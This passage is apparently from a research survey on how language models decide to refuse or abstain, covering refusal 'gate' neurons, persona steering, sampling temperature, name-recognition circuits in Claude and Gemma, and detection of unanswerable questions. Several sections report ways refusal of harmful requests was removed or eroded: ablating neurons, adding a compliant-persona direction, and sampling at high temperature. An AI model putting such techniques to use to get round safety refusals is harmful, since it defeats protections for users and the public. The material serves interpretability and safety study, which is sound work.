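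COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) also uses the word "gate", for neurons that fire only on harmful prompts in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers found these neurons by training transcoders on the model, a mixture-of-experts transformer with 24 layers. Removing the neurons eliminated refusal, but activating them on harmless prompts had no effect, even at high strength, so they are necessary for refusal but not sufficient. This is almost the reverse of Frank's head, which has a small measured effect in both directions.

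The toy gate with k = 2 and b = 7.8 shows how this could happen. Suppose the neurons add 2 to the score of a harmful request and other components add 3. The total is 5 and g is 0.90, so the model refuses. Without the neurons, the score is 3 and g is 0.14, so the model answers. If the other components add only 1 on a harmless request, activating the neurons at their normal strength also gives a score of 3, and the model still answers.

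In this additive version, however, activating the neurons strongly enough would always close the gate. That it failed to do so at high strength suggests that later layers respond to the neurons only in combination with another signal that is missing on harmless prompts, as if the two were multiplied. Alternatively, such strong activity may fall outside the range that later layers can read. In either case, the neurons supply recognition to a later decision and do not meet the third condition for a gate themselves. COAI Research describes them as inputs to the decision. It found the strongest control over refusal, both inducing and suppressing it, in later layers, around 12 to 17, where a single direction was enough.

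### A persona that overrides the refusal

Training gives a chat model a default character, or persona, but its internal states can shift towards others, such as a hostile or a compliant one. Zhong and Li tested whether such shifts affect refusal in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026). They computed a direction for a compliant persona in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B and added it at layer 20. In Llama, the refusal rate on 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4 to 1.6 per cent, but much of the drop came from damage to the model, since 56.2 per cent of its replies were broken text.

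The experiment suggests that persona takes effect late, although the paper's title implies that it comes before refusal. A change at layer 20 does not affect the earlier layers while the model reads the request, so any refusal signal that had formed there remained, yet the model still failed to refuse. Adding the safety-refusal direction at layer 14 did not help, and the model refused only 2.6 per cent of the time. Adding it at layers 22 and 24 brought refusals back to 65.5 per cent. Zhong and Li conclude that persona acts after the model has computed a refusal and before it expresses one.

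To check that the persona direction was responsible, Zhong and Li removed the component along it at various layers. In Llama, refusals recovered to 96.8 per cent after removal at layer 20, but that result was nearly guaranteed, because the software removed the direction immediately after adding it. In a more informative test at layer 22, removing the persona direction restored refusals to 85.9 per cent, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6 per cent. At layer 24 the recovery was only 49.8 per cent, presumably because the effect had spread into other directions by then. Removal at layer 18 changed nothing, as expected, because the persona was not added until layer 20. The narrow window that Zhong and Li report, from layer 20 to 22, may therefore reflect where they added the persona more than where it acts in an undisturbed model.

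The direction's cosine with the safety-refusal direction is only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so it isn't simply refusal with the sign reversed. A state other than the refusal signal can therefore determine whether that signal reaches the reply. The researchers imposed this state, so it is less clear that it is part of the usual decision. It would meet the first condition for a gate only if the model computed it from the request.

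### What the model settles while it reads the request

Within one pass through the network, recognition comes well before the words of a refusal. Researchers can follow the words with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the vector at an intermediate layer and so gives the next token that the model would favour if it stopped there. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, used it on Qwen2.5-7B. The following table puts their result next to those for the two models discussed above:

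| Model | Event | Layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | A probe detects harm with 91% accuracy | 7 of 24 | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | The candidate head reads the political signal | 17 of 36 | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | Later heads amplify it | 22–23 of 36 | 61–64% |
| Qwen3-8B | Refusal words first become visible | 24 of 36 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Sorry" becomes the top prediction | 22–23 of 28 | 79–82% |
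| GPT-OSS-20B | The refusal consolidates | 20 of 24 | 83% |

The models and measures differ, so the exact order across rows means little. But within each model, the signal appears before the wording.

Howard and colleagues also trained a linear readout on the state at the last token of the prompt. In seven models, it predicted whether the reply would be a refusal with an AUROC between 0.992 and 0.996. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The prompt therefore determined the whole reply, so some function of the model's states after reading the prompt had to predict the outcome. The result shows that a linear function of one vector is nearly enough. This is still a prediction, and Howard and colleagues note that their readout of words does not locate a causal decision point.

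Frank's interchange test gives causal evidence about when a refusal is decided. It replaces the head's activity only at the prompt tokens and lets the rest of the run proceed normally. Any effect on the answer therefore begins while the model processes the prompt, as the second condition for a gate requires. But the head's necessity is only 1.1 per cent, so it accounts for only a small part of the decision at that stage.

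Kompella and Mahajan conclude from their repeated pushes on Sarvam-30B that the model decides whether to refuse over the course of generation, not in a single pass. A single push at layer 10 raised the log-probability of refusal words by 1.7 nats at that layer, but by layer 18 the value was −39.7 with the push and −38.4 without it. These figures are limited evidence for what the model would write later, because refusal words had practically no chance of coming next in either run. An artificial push can also fade where the model's own signal would persist.

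The evidence for a late decision is stronger in reasoning models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) cut chains of reasoning after each sentence and had the model complete them ten times from every cut. An automatic judge scored how harmful the replies were. The study focuses on prompts for which different chains led to different outcomes, but the outcome hardly varied once a chain was complete. If every score were 0 or 1, the threshold for including a prompt would require at least a quarter of its chains to end in the less common outcome. For these prompts, the written reasoning, not the request alone, determines whether the model refuses. Because the researchers selected such prompts, the result does not show how common they are.

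### A decision that exists only as a probability

When chat software samples the next token, it first divides every token's score by a setting called temperature, T, and then applies the softmax to get probabilities. A higher T makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the first token of a refusal scores 3 points more than the first token of an answer, and all other tokens have negligible probability. At T = 1, the refusal has a probability of 95 per cent. At T = 2, the lead shrinks to 1.5 points and the probability falls to 82 per cent. Greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, would produce the refusal every time.

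Temperature changes only the choice of tokens, so a model's state at the end of a given prompt is the same under greedy decoding and sampling. Howard and colleagues compared greedy replies with replies sampled at a temperature of 2, using seven models and three sets of prompts. When a model had refused a request under greedy decoding, an average of 91.9 per cent of its sampled replies were also refusals. However, between 14.5 and 38.2 per cent of the refused requests, depending on the model and the prompts, received at least one coherent reply other than a refusal in ten attempts.

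If every request had the same 8.1 per cent chance of losing its refusal, about 57 per cent would lose it at least once in ten attempts. The observed share is lower. Part of the difference comes from broken text, which counts as a lost refusal but not as a coherent reply. The rest suggests that the risk is uneven: the model refuses many requests almost every time, while some lie close to the boundary between refusing and answering.

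For requests near the boundary, the model has computed only a probability of refusing before its first word, like a value of g between 0 and 1 in the toy formula. The first few sampled tokens then determine whether it refuses. In Qwen2.5-7B, 87 of 91 greedy refusals in one set of harmful prompts began with "I'm sorry, but I". At T = 2, 43 per cent of the samples for refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of these no longer matched any known opening of a refusal, and the others refused in different words. Features associated with refusal were also active less often in the first few tokens than at T = 1, so the choice of tokens affected the model's internal state.

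Howard and colleagues use the early signal to build a gate outside the model. Their software first decodes greedily and checks whether the opening matches a known refusal. If it does, the user gets the greedy refusal. Otherwise, the software discards the greedy tokens and samples a reply from the prompt. This check turns the model's probability of refusing into a yes-or-no decision, which ordinary sampling leaves to chance. It raised the share of refusals that survived at a temperature of 2 from 91.9 to 98.3 per cent.

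## How recognising a name switches off a default refusal

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologises instead of naming one. Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of features that promote declining and seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. A well-known name turns these features off, so in this circuit answering depends on the model recognising the name. Recognition of harm cannot explain the apology, because the question is harmless.

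### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

The full prompt was "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word." Two competing pathways affect the first token of the reply. Features related to sports push the model towards the name of a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features pushes it more strongly towards "I apologize". These features are labelled "can't answer" because they are active in texts where the assistant questions the premise of a request or says it lacks information.

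The "can't answer" features receive input from features that respond to almost any text in chat format, so Lindsey and colleagues infer that they are on by default. When the prompt had no chat markers, the same model invented the answer "pickleball", which also fits this inference. A group of "unknown name" features provides further input. The separate tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate this group, so it too seems to come on whenever a name appears, without any evidence that the person is obscure.

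When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. With little competition from that group, the sports pathway leads the model to answer "Basketball".

A model that refuses by default only has to recognise the names it knows, which avoids the difficulty the competition account has with invented names.

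An attribution graph is a hypothesis, so Lindsey and colleagues tested this one by changing the features in the original model. When they activated the "known" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. They had identified these features on the Jordan prompt, so the model should have replied "basketball" if the features carried Jordan's sport. The reply "chess" suggests that the features control whether the model answers but don't supply the answer, which fits the definition of a gate. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that suppressing the "unknown name" or "can't answer" features also made the model claim that Batkin plays chess.

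Turning an answer into a refusal proved harder. Suppressing the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", which are about as close to declining as a one-word reply can get. Activating the "unknown name" features on that prompt did not produce a refusal. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. The evidence that these features can turn a refusal into an answer is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reverse, and all of it comes from a handful of prompts.

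### A familiar name with no fact behind it

When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the paper that reports these examples.

None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. Activating them made the model invent a paper, and stronger activation increased the effect. Several of these features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly suppressed them, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and the model eventually declined.

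A small formula with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let k, between 0 and 1, be how strongly the model recognises a name. Suppose the chat format adds 3 to the activity of the "can't answer" features, an unfamiliar name adds up to 2, and recognition subtracts up to 5:

c = max(0, 3 + 2(1 − k) − 5k).

The model declines if c is greater than 2, the strength of the pathway that leads to an answer.

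| Name | k | c | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | 0 | 5.0 | Declines |
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 0.0 | Answers correctly |
| Andrej Karpathy | 0.6 | 0.8 | Invents a paper |
| Andrej Karpathy, with recognition suppressed | 0.2 | 3.6 | Declines |

Karpathy's name is familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, although the model cannot recall a paper by him. Anthropic describes such misfires as cases where the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The Karpathy example is milder, because the model evidently associates him with deep learning and guesses a famous paper from that field. Partial knowledge may be more dangerous than name recognition alone, since it switches off the refusal and also makes the invented answer plausible.

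The formula has a term for the name but none for what the user wants to know about it. Under the failure-of-retrieval account in the second section, the gate registers whether retrieval has succeeded. In the Karpathy case, the circuit seems to rely instead on an early sign that retrieval is likely to succeed. The label "known answer" is misleading because these features can be active when the model has no correct answer.

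Such a gate would also let through an invalid question about a famous person. Suppose a user asks in which year Michael Jordan won the singles title at Wimbledon. He never won it, but his name would suppress the default refusal as effectively as it does in the question about his sport. The model would then correct the question only if some other computation detected the false premise. That computation could act through the same "can't answer" features, since they are also active where the assistant corrects a premise, but the experiments on Jordan and Karpathy do not test this. A question about the curl of x² + y² + z² is also invalid, because curl is defined for vector fields and this function is a scalar. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that familiar topics suppress the default just as familiar names do, so the well-known word "curl" might make an answer more likely.

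### Known and unknown names in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found related features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the models to complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, counted it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. This division is approximate, because a model can guess facts about an unfamiliar name or recognise a name without knowing the facts tested.

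To find the features, Ferrando and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to the state at the last token of each name. For each feature, they computed the share of unknown names on which it was active minus the share of known names. A feature active on 80 per cent of unknown players and 10 per cent of known ones would score 0.70. They ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types of name, so a feature that scored 0.70 for players but 0.20 for songs would count as 0.20. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2 per cent of ordinary tokens. To find features that mark known names, they repeated the search with the subtraction reversed.

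The best general features lay in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the separation between known and unknown names rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. One feature was active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the invented player "Wilson Brown", on "Turquoise Submarine" and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". In the completion sentences, the words that specify the fact come after the name, so the features at the name classify the name alone and cannot depend on which fact the sentence will ask for.

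Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names of each type. Raising the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every time. It can also block a correct answer, as when the model declined to give LeBron James's birthplace. Raising the "known" feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly, although in one example the model invented a birth date for Wilson Brown. Preventing the model's components from writing the "unknown" direction to the residual stream reduced refusals much more. Effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

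Unlike Du and Hu, Ferrando and colleagues changed the state only at prompt tokens, so the effect began before the reply, as the second condition for a gate requires. But the vectors they added were about twice as long as the state. They added them at the template tokens after the question as well as at the name, so the direction may have directly promoted a refusal at those template tokens. This could help explain why raising an "unknown" feature was enough to produce refusals in Gemma but not in Claude.

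The counts are somewhat uncertain because Ferrando and colleagues searched the replies for common expressions of ignorance, which can miss a reply that denies the person's existence. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) sorts replies into finer categories: plain refusals, claims that the entity or premise is invalid, and expressions of uncertainty. Its judge classifies each reply without being shown which intervention produced it.

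### How the same features affect retrieval

Attention heads in the upper layers extract facts from a name and carry them to the end of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues found that two such heads in Gemma 2 2B, at layers 18 and 20, attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the "unknown" feature at the last token of a name reduced this attention even when the name was known, and raising the "known" feature increased it.

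These features thus affect both whether the model declines and how much information it extracts, which makes the refusals harder to interpret. The "unknown" feature might trigger a refusal independently of retrieval. Or it might weaken retrieval, so that the model declines because too little information arrives, as the failure-of-retrieval account would predict. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by raising the feature while holding the attention weights at their normal values. If the model still declined, the feature would have an effect on refusal that doesn't depend on these heads.

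The features had a smaller effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it was sure it knew a given player or film. Steering moved the scores in the expected direction, but the unsteered model favoured "Yes" even for unknown names. A model can therefore distinguish known from unknown names internally and still answer poorly when asked directly about its knowledge.

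They also looked for a signal at the template tokens that follow the question. In the older Gemma 2B chat model, one feature at these tokens was more active before wrong answers than before correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, this feature responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed. The comparison included only questions the model answered, so the signal was present to some degree when the model went on to answer incorrectly.

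### What fine-tuning adds

Ferrando and colleagues studied Gemma 2 using sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, which had not been trained to decline requests as an assistant. The features they found still controlled refusals in the chat model, so they conclude that chat training probably reused an existing ability to recognise names. This ability is useful to a base model because it helps regulate how much information the model extracts from a name when predicting the next word.

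In Claude 3.5 Haiku, part of the default refusal comes from features tied to the chat format, which suggests that fine-tuning added the tendency to decline and connected it to recognition that already existed. Weng and colleagues found a similar division for harmful requests: tuning strengthened the push towards refusal much more consistently than it improved the recognition of harm. The Gemma experiment shows that features already in the base model can control refusals, but it doesn't show that the chat model relies on them alone, because a dictionary trained on the base model is poorly suited to finding features that tuning created.

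An informal experiment on the base version of Gemma 2 2B tried to test such features in Arabic as well as English. It took the features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin and added them to the sentence about Batkin. In English, the probability of "basketball" as the next word rose from 3.4 to 12.5 per cent at double strength, making it the most likely word. In Arabic, the probability of the word for "ball" rose from 18.7 to 28.0 per cent at normal strength but fell to 5.2 per cent at double strength.

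This is weak evidence about a gate in either language. The base model has no default refusal to switch off, and the added features probably include Jordan's association with basketball, so the experiment may just have transferred an answer. Removing the same features from the English sentence about Jordan lowered the probability of "basketball" about as much as removing an equal number of random features did. Whether the default refusal works equally well in different languages therefore remains open.

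### A partial test on other small models

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested whether a single direction can turn invented answers into refusals in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and the newer Qwen3-1.7B. The 784 questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly, answered 402 wrongly, and declined 147.

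All 147 refusals were to questions about recent events, nearly all of which name a year. The model declined none of the obscure older questions, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. When asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, for example, it confidently named the wrong actor. Its refusals therefore seem to depend on a sign that the question is too recent, not on whether the model has the answer. This resembles the Karpathy case, except that the cue is a date rather than a name.

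The date is only part of the explanation. To measure what the internal state adds, Kazei compared probes of that state before the first output token with classifiers that used only features of the prompt, such as its wording, subject and expected difficulty. The probes were better at distinguishing upcoming refusals from wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B the advantage was only 2.2 points, which is within the noise.

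A single push along a late-layer direction made the first token a refusal opening in every case in Qwen and Gemma. In Qwen, only about a third of these openings became complete refusals, and the other replies went on to answer. The share was again about a third when Kazei forced the same opening words without changing the internal state, so the push seems to have affected only the choice of opening. In Gemma, 87 per cent of the openings became refusals when the push was larger than the state itself, but only 30 to 40 per cent did with smaller pushes.

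Pushing Qwen the opposite way along the direction turned most refusals into invented answers and left originally correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that the direction controls whether the reply opens with a refusal, not the knowledge behind the reply. The direction doesn't meet the third condition for a gate, though, because the whole reply often doesn't change.

Kazei also found no concentrated feature for invented answers in Qwen3-1.7B, and suggests that they arise when the model tries to answer as usual but lacks a fact. Trying to answer may be the default in that model, unlike in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Kazei did not test whether "known entity" features inhibit a refusal, so the experiments neither confirm nor refute the circuit in Claude.

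### A switch or a graded quantity

In the formula for Karpathy, recognition varies by degree, but the reply has only two possible outcomes. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, propose a similar two-stage account, in which the model first estimates its confidence in an answer and then compares that estimate with a threshold to decide whether to abstain.

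They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability it assigned to its choice, after a correction that brought these probabilities closer to its actual accuracy. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1 per cent, compared with 63.7 per cent when it had to answer everything. The confidence from the first round, C, predicted abstention in the second much better than the difficulty of the question or its wording did. The fitted relation is approximately

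P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^((C − 0.77)/0.20)).

The probability of abstaining falls gradually as confidence rises, from 0.73 at 57 per cent confidence to 0.5 at the 77 per cent threshold and 0.27 at 97 per cent. Kumaran and colleagues describe this as a soft rule rather than an all-or-nothing one.

A gradual curve across many questions does not show that the gate is gradual on any one of them. The researchers used greedy decoding for GPT-4o, which in principle gives one decision per prompt, so the value 0.73 means that GPT-4o abstained on about 73 per cent of the questions with that measured confidence. A sharp internal threshold would produce the same curve if C tracked the relevant internal quantity only roughly. There is evidence that C is only a rough measure. In a separate run, each model rated how likely its own answer was to be correct, and in all four models tested this rating helped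 to predict abstention even after controlling for C.

Kumaran and colleagues also steered the internal states of Gemma 3 27B at the last token of the prompt. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2 per cent of the questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 per cent. The rate changed steadily with the strength of the push. Each push was at most 6 per cent of the typical length of the state. This is far smaller than the pushes Ferrando and colleagues used, so damage to the model is a less likely explanation for the change.

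The steering may have changed more than confidence. The researchers built the direction by comparing questions where the best answer scored far above the abstention option with questions where it scored only slightly above, so the direction could act on the abstention option itself. They attribute 67.1 per cent of the effect to a shift in confidence between the answers and that option. But under greedy decoding, the model abstains exactly when the abstention option is the most probable, so this measure of confidence overlaps heavily with the outcome it is meant to explain.

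The signal also differs from recognition of a name. In Gemma 3 27B, the model's internal state at the end of the question, before the four options, contained almost no information about its later confidence. At the last token before the answer, a linear probe explained 58 per cent of the variation in that confidence. The estimate apparently depends on comparing candidate answers, so a familiar name would not be enough to produce it. It fits the failure-of-retrieval account better than the name circuit does, although the model was given the candidates here and would have to retrieve them for an ordinary question.

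Instructions can change the confidence threshold at which a model answers. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only above a stated confidence, it abstained more often as the stated value rose. It was also more cautious than instructed. When its measured confidence was 80 per cent, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a stated threshold of about 46 per cent. The original wording had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, so the researchers tested 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, the model abstained on more than 80 per cent of the questions at a stated threshold of 100 per cent. The researchers used the most effective paraphrase in the main experiment.

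A role can have a similar effect. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a system message told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student. Asked for the square root of 27, the model replied "I don't know!" and suggested playing with blocks. Without the message, or when told it was a graduate student, it correctly answered 3√3. In the attribution graph, features for preschool led to features for young children and for playing the part of a child, which promoted "I don't know". The model said it didn't know an answer it could work out, so the state behind such a reply does not necessarily reflect what the model knows.

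A feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" also contributed. It was active for the graduate student too, so it was not enough by itself to make the model decline. It was inactive when the preschool persona answered the square root of 25, and raising its activation there made the persona more likely to decline. In terms of the toy gate, the role may lower the evidence needed to decline, so that a difficulty signal that usually has no effect becomes sufficient. Anthropic presents the case as a preliminary look at one attribution graph, and it does not establish how often roles change refusals this way.

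## Questions that the given information cannot settle

Some questions call for abstention no matter how much the model knows. A question is unanswerable from context if an answer may exist but the supplied text does not determine it. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2026) gives the example of a passage that places Norman architecture in England after Anglo-Saxon and before Early Gothic, paired with a question about which style came after Early Gothic. A model that has to answer from the passage should say that the passage does not contain the answer. Unlike with an invented name, the model may well remember an answer from its training, so it cannot rely on a failure to recall one and has to compare the question with the text.

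Other questions contain a false premise, such as "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?", an example from *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026). The paper accepts a response that declines to answer, or one that points out the mistaken assumption and perhaps answers a corrected question, for instance about ordinary leopards. To do either for the right reason, the model needs a fact that contradicts the question, whereas in the architecture example it has to notice that a fact is missing. Both kinds of recognition could feed the same gate.

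### A direction chosen by its effect on the reply

Lavi and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on four collections of passages with questions, half of them answerable. They prompted the models to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer. They then computed a candidate difference-of-means direction for every layer and every template token after the question.

To choose among the candidates, they added each one to the model's state at its own layer and token, using a separate set of questions. They then computed

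ψ = average of log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that the reply begins with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". If a candidate raises p from 0.2 to 0.9 on some question, the logarithm rises from −1.4 to 2.2. The candidate with the highest ψ became the unanswerability direction, and it always came from a layer near the middle of the model.

This method passes over directions that separate the two kinds of question but leave the reply unchanged. It could also favour a direction that only promotes the token "un". In that case, the direction should flag about as many unanswerable questions as the model declines. The table gives both figures, as percentages of the unanswerable questions in each collection:

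| Collection | Llama 3: abstains unprompted | Llama 3: abstains when instructed | Llama 3: direction flags | Gemma 3: abstains unprompted | Gemma 3: abstains when instructed | Gemma 3: direction flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30.1 | 57.3 | 80.3 | 24.4 | 64.9 | 81.6 |
| RepLiQA | 15.4 | 41.9 | 96.1 | 8.4 | 33.1 | 90.7 |
| Natural Questions | 47.9 | 63.7 | 80.0 | 57.1 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
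| MuSiQue | 69.1 | 89.1 | 77.8 | 48.8 | 82.3 | 71.9 |

Without the instruction in the prompt, the models abstained on between 8.4 and 69.1 per cent of the unanswerable questions. It is fairer to compare the direction with the replies the models gave when instructed, because the researchers computed the direction with the instruction in the prompt. The direction flagged more than twice as many unanswerable questions as the models declined on RepLiQA, whose documents do not appear on the web, but fewer than they declined on MuSiQue.

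These percentages do not account for false alarms, in which answerable questions are wrongly flagged. The gap varies more between collections under macro F1, a score out of 100 that also penalises false alarms. On RepLiQA, the direction scored 89.0 for Gemma 3 and the model's instructed replies scored 62.3. On Natural Questions, they scored 80.6 and 80.8 respectively. Gemma 3 therefore acted on nearly everything the direction could detect in Natural Questions, but on much less of it in RepLiQA.

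Steering strongly affected abstention in both directions. Lavi and colleagues changed the state at only one layer and one template token, so the test meets the second condition for a gate. When they pushed hardest towards unanswerability, the models abstained on 96.8 per cent of unanswerable questions and 95.2 per cent of answerable ones. When they pushed hardest the other way, the rates were 19.4 and 2.0 per cent. This is good evidence for the third condition, although they had selected the direction for its effect on abstention and do not report a comparison with random directions alongside these results.

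### Transfer to other questions

The fourth condition is that the same state works across many contents. When Lavi and colleagues moved an ordinary trained classifier to a new collection, it flagged 30.2 percentage points fewer unanswerable questions on average, while the direction flagged 7.4 points fewer. The smaller drop overstates how well the direction transfers. In Llama 3, the direction from SQuAD flagged 97.9 per cent of the unanswerable questions in MuSiQue, but its macro F1 there was only 48.6, so it must have flagged most of the answerable questions too. When the researchers kept the direction but adjusted the cut-off for MuSiQue, macro F1 rose to 77.0, almost the same as the 77.1 for the direction from MuSiQue.

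The collections therefore seem to share a direction but need different thresholds. Researchers can correct for this, but a gate with one fixed threshold would close too often on some kinds of passage and too rarely on others. The directions also carried over to questions with no agreed answer, with F1 scores between 71.3 and 78.7 after adjustment. On questions with false premises, they scored only 59.1 to 61.9, not far above guessing.

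Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, found less consistent results across a wider range of tasks. They searched Gemma 2 for single sparse autoencoder features that predict whether a SQuAD question is answerable. The best features were right about 80 per cent of the time on SQuAD, and a linear probe about 90 per cent. The researchers then tested the features and the probe on other tasks. Several features worked well when a problem left out a needed value, for example by giving n and u but asking for n × t. However, the top features did badly on yes-or-no questions about passages, and the linear probe did badly on questions about the ages of real and unfamiliar celebrities.

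An earlier layer had better features for these tasks, but the search on SQuAD had not picked them. This suggests that the model has several detectors for different kinds of missing information rather than one general feature. Part of the failure may also come from the cut-off, which Heindrich and colleagues fitted on SQuAD and did not refit for these tasks.

### Confidence and answerability

An informal experiment, described only in a forum post, suggests a much wider gap between recognizing unanswerable questions and abstaining from answering them. It used SelfAware, a set of 3,369 questions, of which 1,031 have no settled answer because they are, for example, philosophical or about the future. A probe on the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B at the last prompt token distinguished these from the answerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups)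 of 97.4 per cent, but the model abstained on only 24.4 per cent of the unanswerable ones.

The post's counts also show that the model abstained on 641 of 2,337 answerable questions, or 27.4 per cent. Some of those abstentions may have been sensible because the model didn't know the answer. But overall, the model was no more likely to abstain on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. This evidence is thin because it covers one model, and a small language model sorted the replies, of which a person checked only 15. A reply that sets out several views on a philosophical question could count as either an answer or an abstention. The experiment also didn't change any internal states, so it shows only a correlation.

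A larger study of SelfAware offers a reason why abstention might be unrelated to answerability. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and sorted the questions into three groups. For each question, he measured the model's confidence from the probabilities of its output tokens. He also trained a probe to read answerability from the state at the end of the prompt. The averages for Gemma 2 2B, in standardised units, were:

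| Question | Confidence in the answer | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, and the model was right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, and the model was wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates right answers from the rest but hardly separates wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. The answerability score identifies unanswerable questions but does not vary with whether the model was right. Across the five models, a classifier that used only confidence separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67. With internal states, the AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99.

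The probe's training might have produced this pattern, since answerable questions had the same label whether the model got them right or wrong. Wagner therefore retrained the probe without the questions the model had got wrong. It still grouped those questions with the other answerable ones, separating them from the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98.

Kumaran and colleagues found that models abstain when their confidence is low, but every question in their experiments had a correct option. A gate based only on confidence would handle unanswerable questions much like difficult ones, and would do still worse on questions with false premises. Wagner tested models on CREPE, a collection of real questions from an online forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. Classifiers that used confidence to identify these questions scored between 0.50 and 0.58, so the models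 were almost as confident when answering them as when answering the rest.

### What reasoning models write about flawed problems

Reasoning models have more opportunity to detect a flaw before they reply. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on flawed mathematics problems. Most of the problems had a necessary detail deleted or blurred, or an unrealistic condition added. The prompt forbade extra assumptions and told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The models gave that reply on 16.9 to 54.2 per cent of 284 competition-style problems and 30.7 to 82.3 per cent of 300 simpler word problems.

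Some models failed by inventing the missing detail and calculating an answer from it. Others kept reasoning until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens, often after noting that something was missing. The weakest model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Llama 8B, abstained on 16.9 per cent of the competition problems, invented an answer on 27.8 per cent and did not finish on 55.3 per cent. Counting both kinds of failure as answers would overstate how often the model answers a flawed problem.

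Liu and colleagues then interrupted the reasoning at several points and asked for a final answer. In more than half of the cases that never finished, the model correctly abstained at least once when interrupted. The researchers also asked the model to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and it often gave the right reason. Because that request reveals that there is a flaw, it tests whether the model can find the flaw when prompted. The interruptions asked only for an answer, so they are better evidence that the model had noticed the flaw.

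The internal evidence comes from linear probes on the output of attention layers. The probes' accuracy rose during the reasoning and exceeded 80 per cent for most models by the end. The signal therefore seems to build up as the model reasons, and it may partly reflect what the model has just written. Writing a sentence such as "the problem lacks information" would leave a trace in the internal states whether or not a separate judgement had produced the sentence.

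When the failing models said "I don't know" at an interruption, they gave the words a lower probability than models that went on to abstain. Liu and colleagues conclude that recognition is present but too weak to stop the reasoning. To test a remedy, they monitored the reasoning with a probe. When the probe indicated a flaw, the software inserted an instruction not to guess and ended the reasoning early. On the competition problems, this raised the weakest model's abstention rate from 16.9 to 60.9 per cent and the strongest model's from 54.2 to 78.2 per cent. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. Ending the reasoning early without the instruction raised the weakest model's rate only to 26.1 per cent and produced more invented answers, so much of the improvement came from the instruction.

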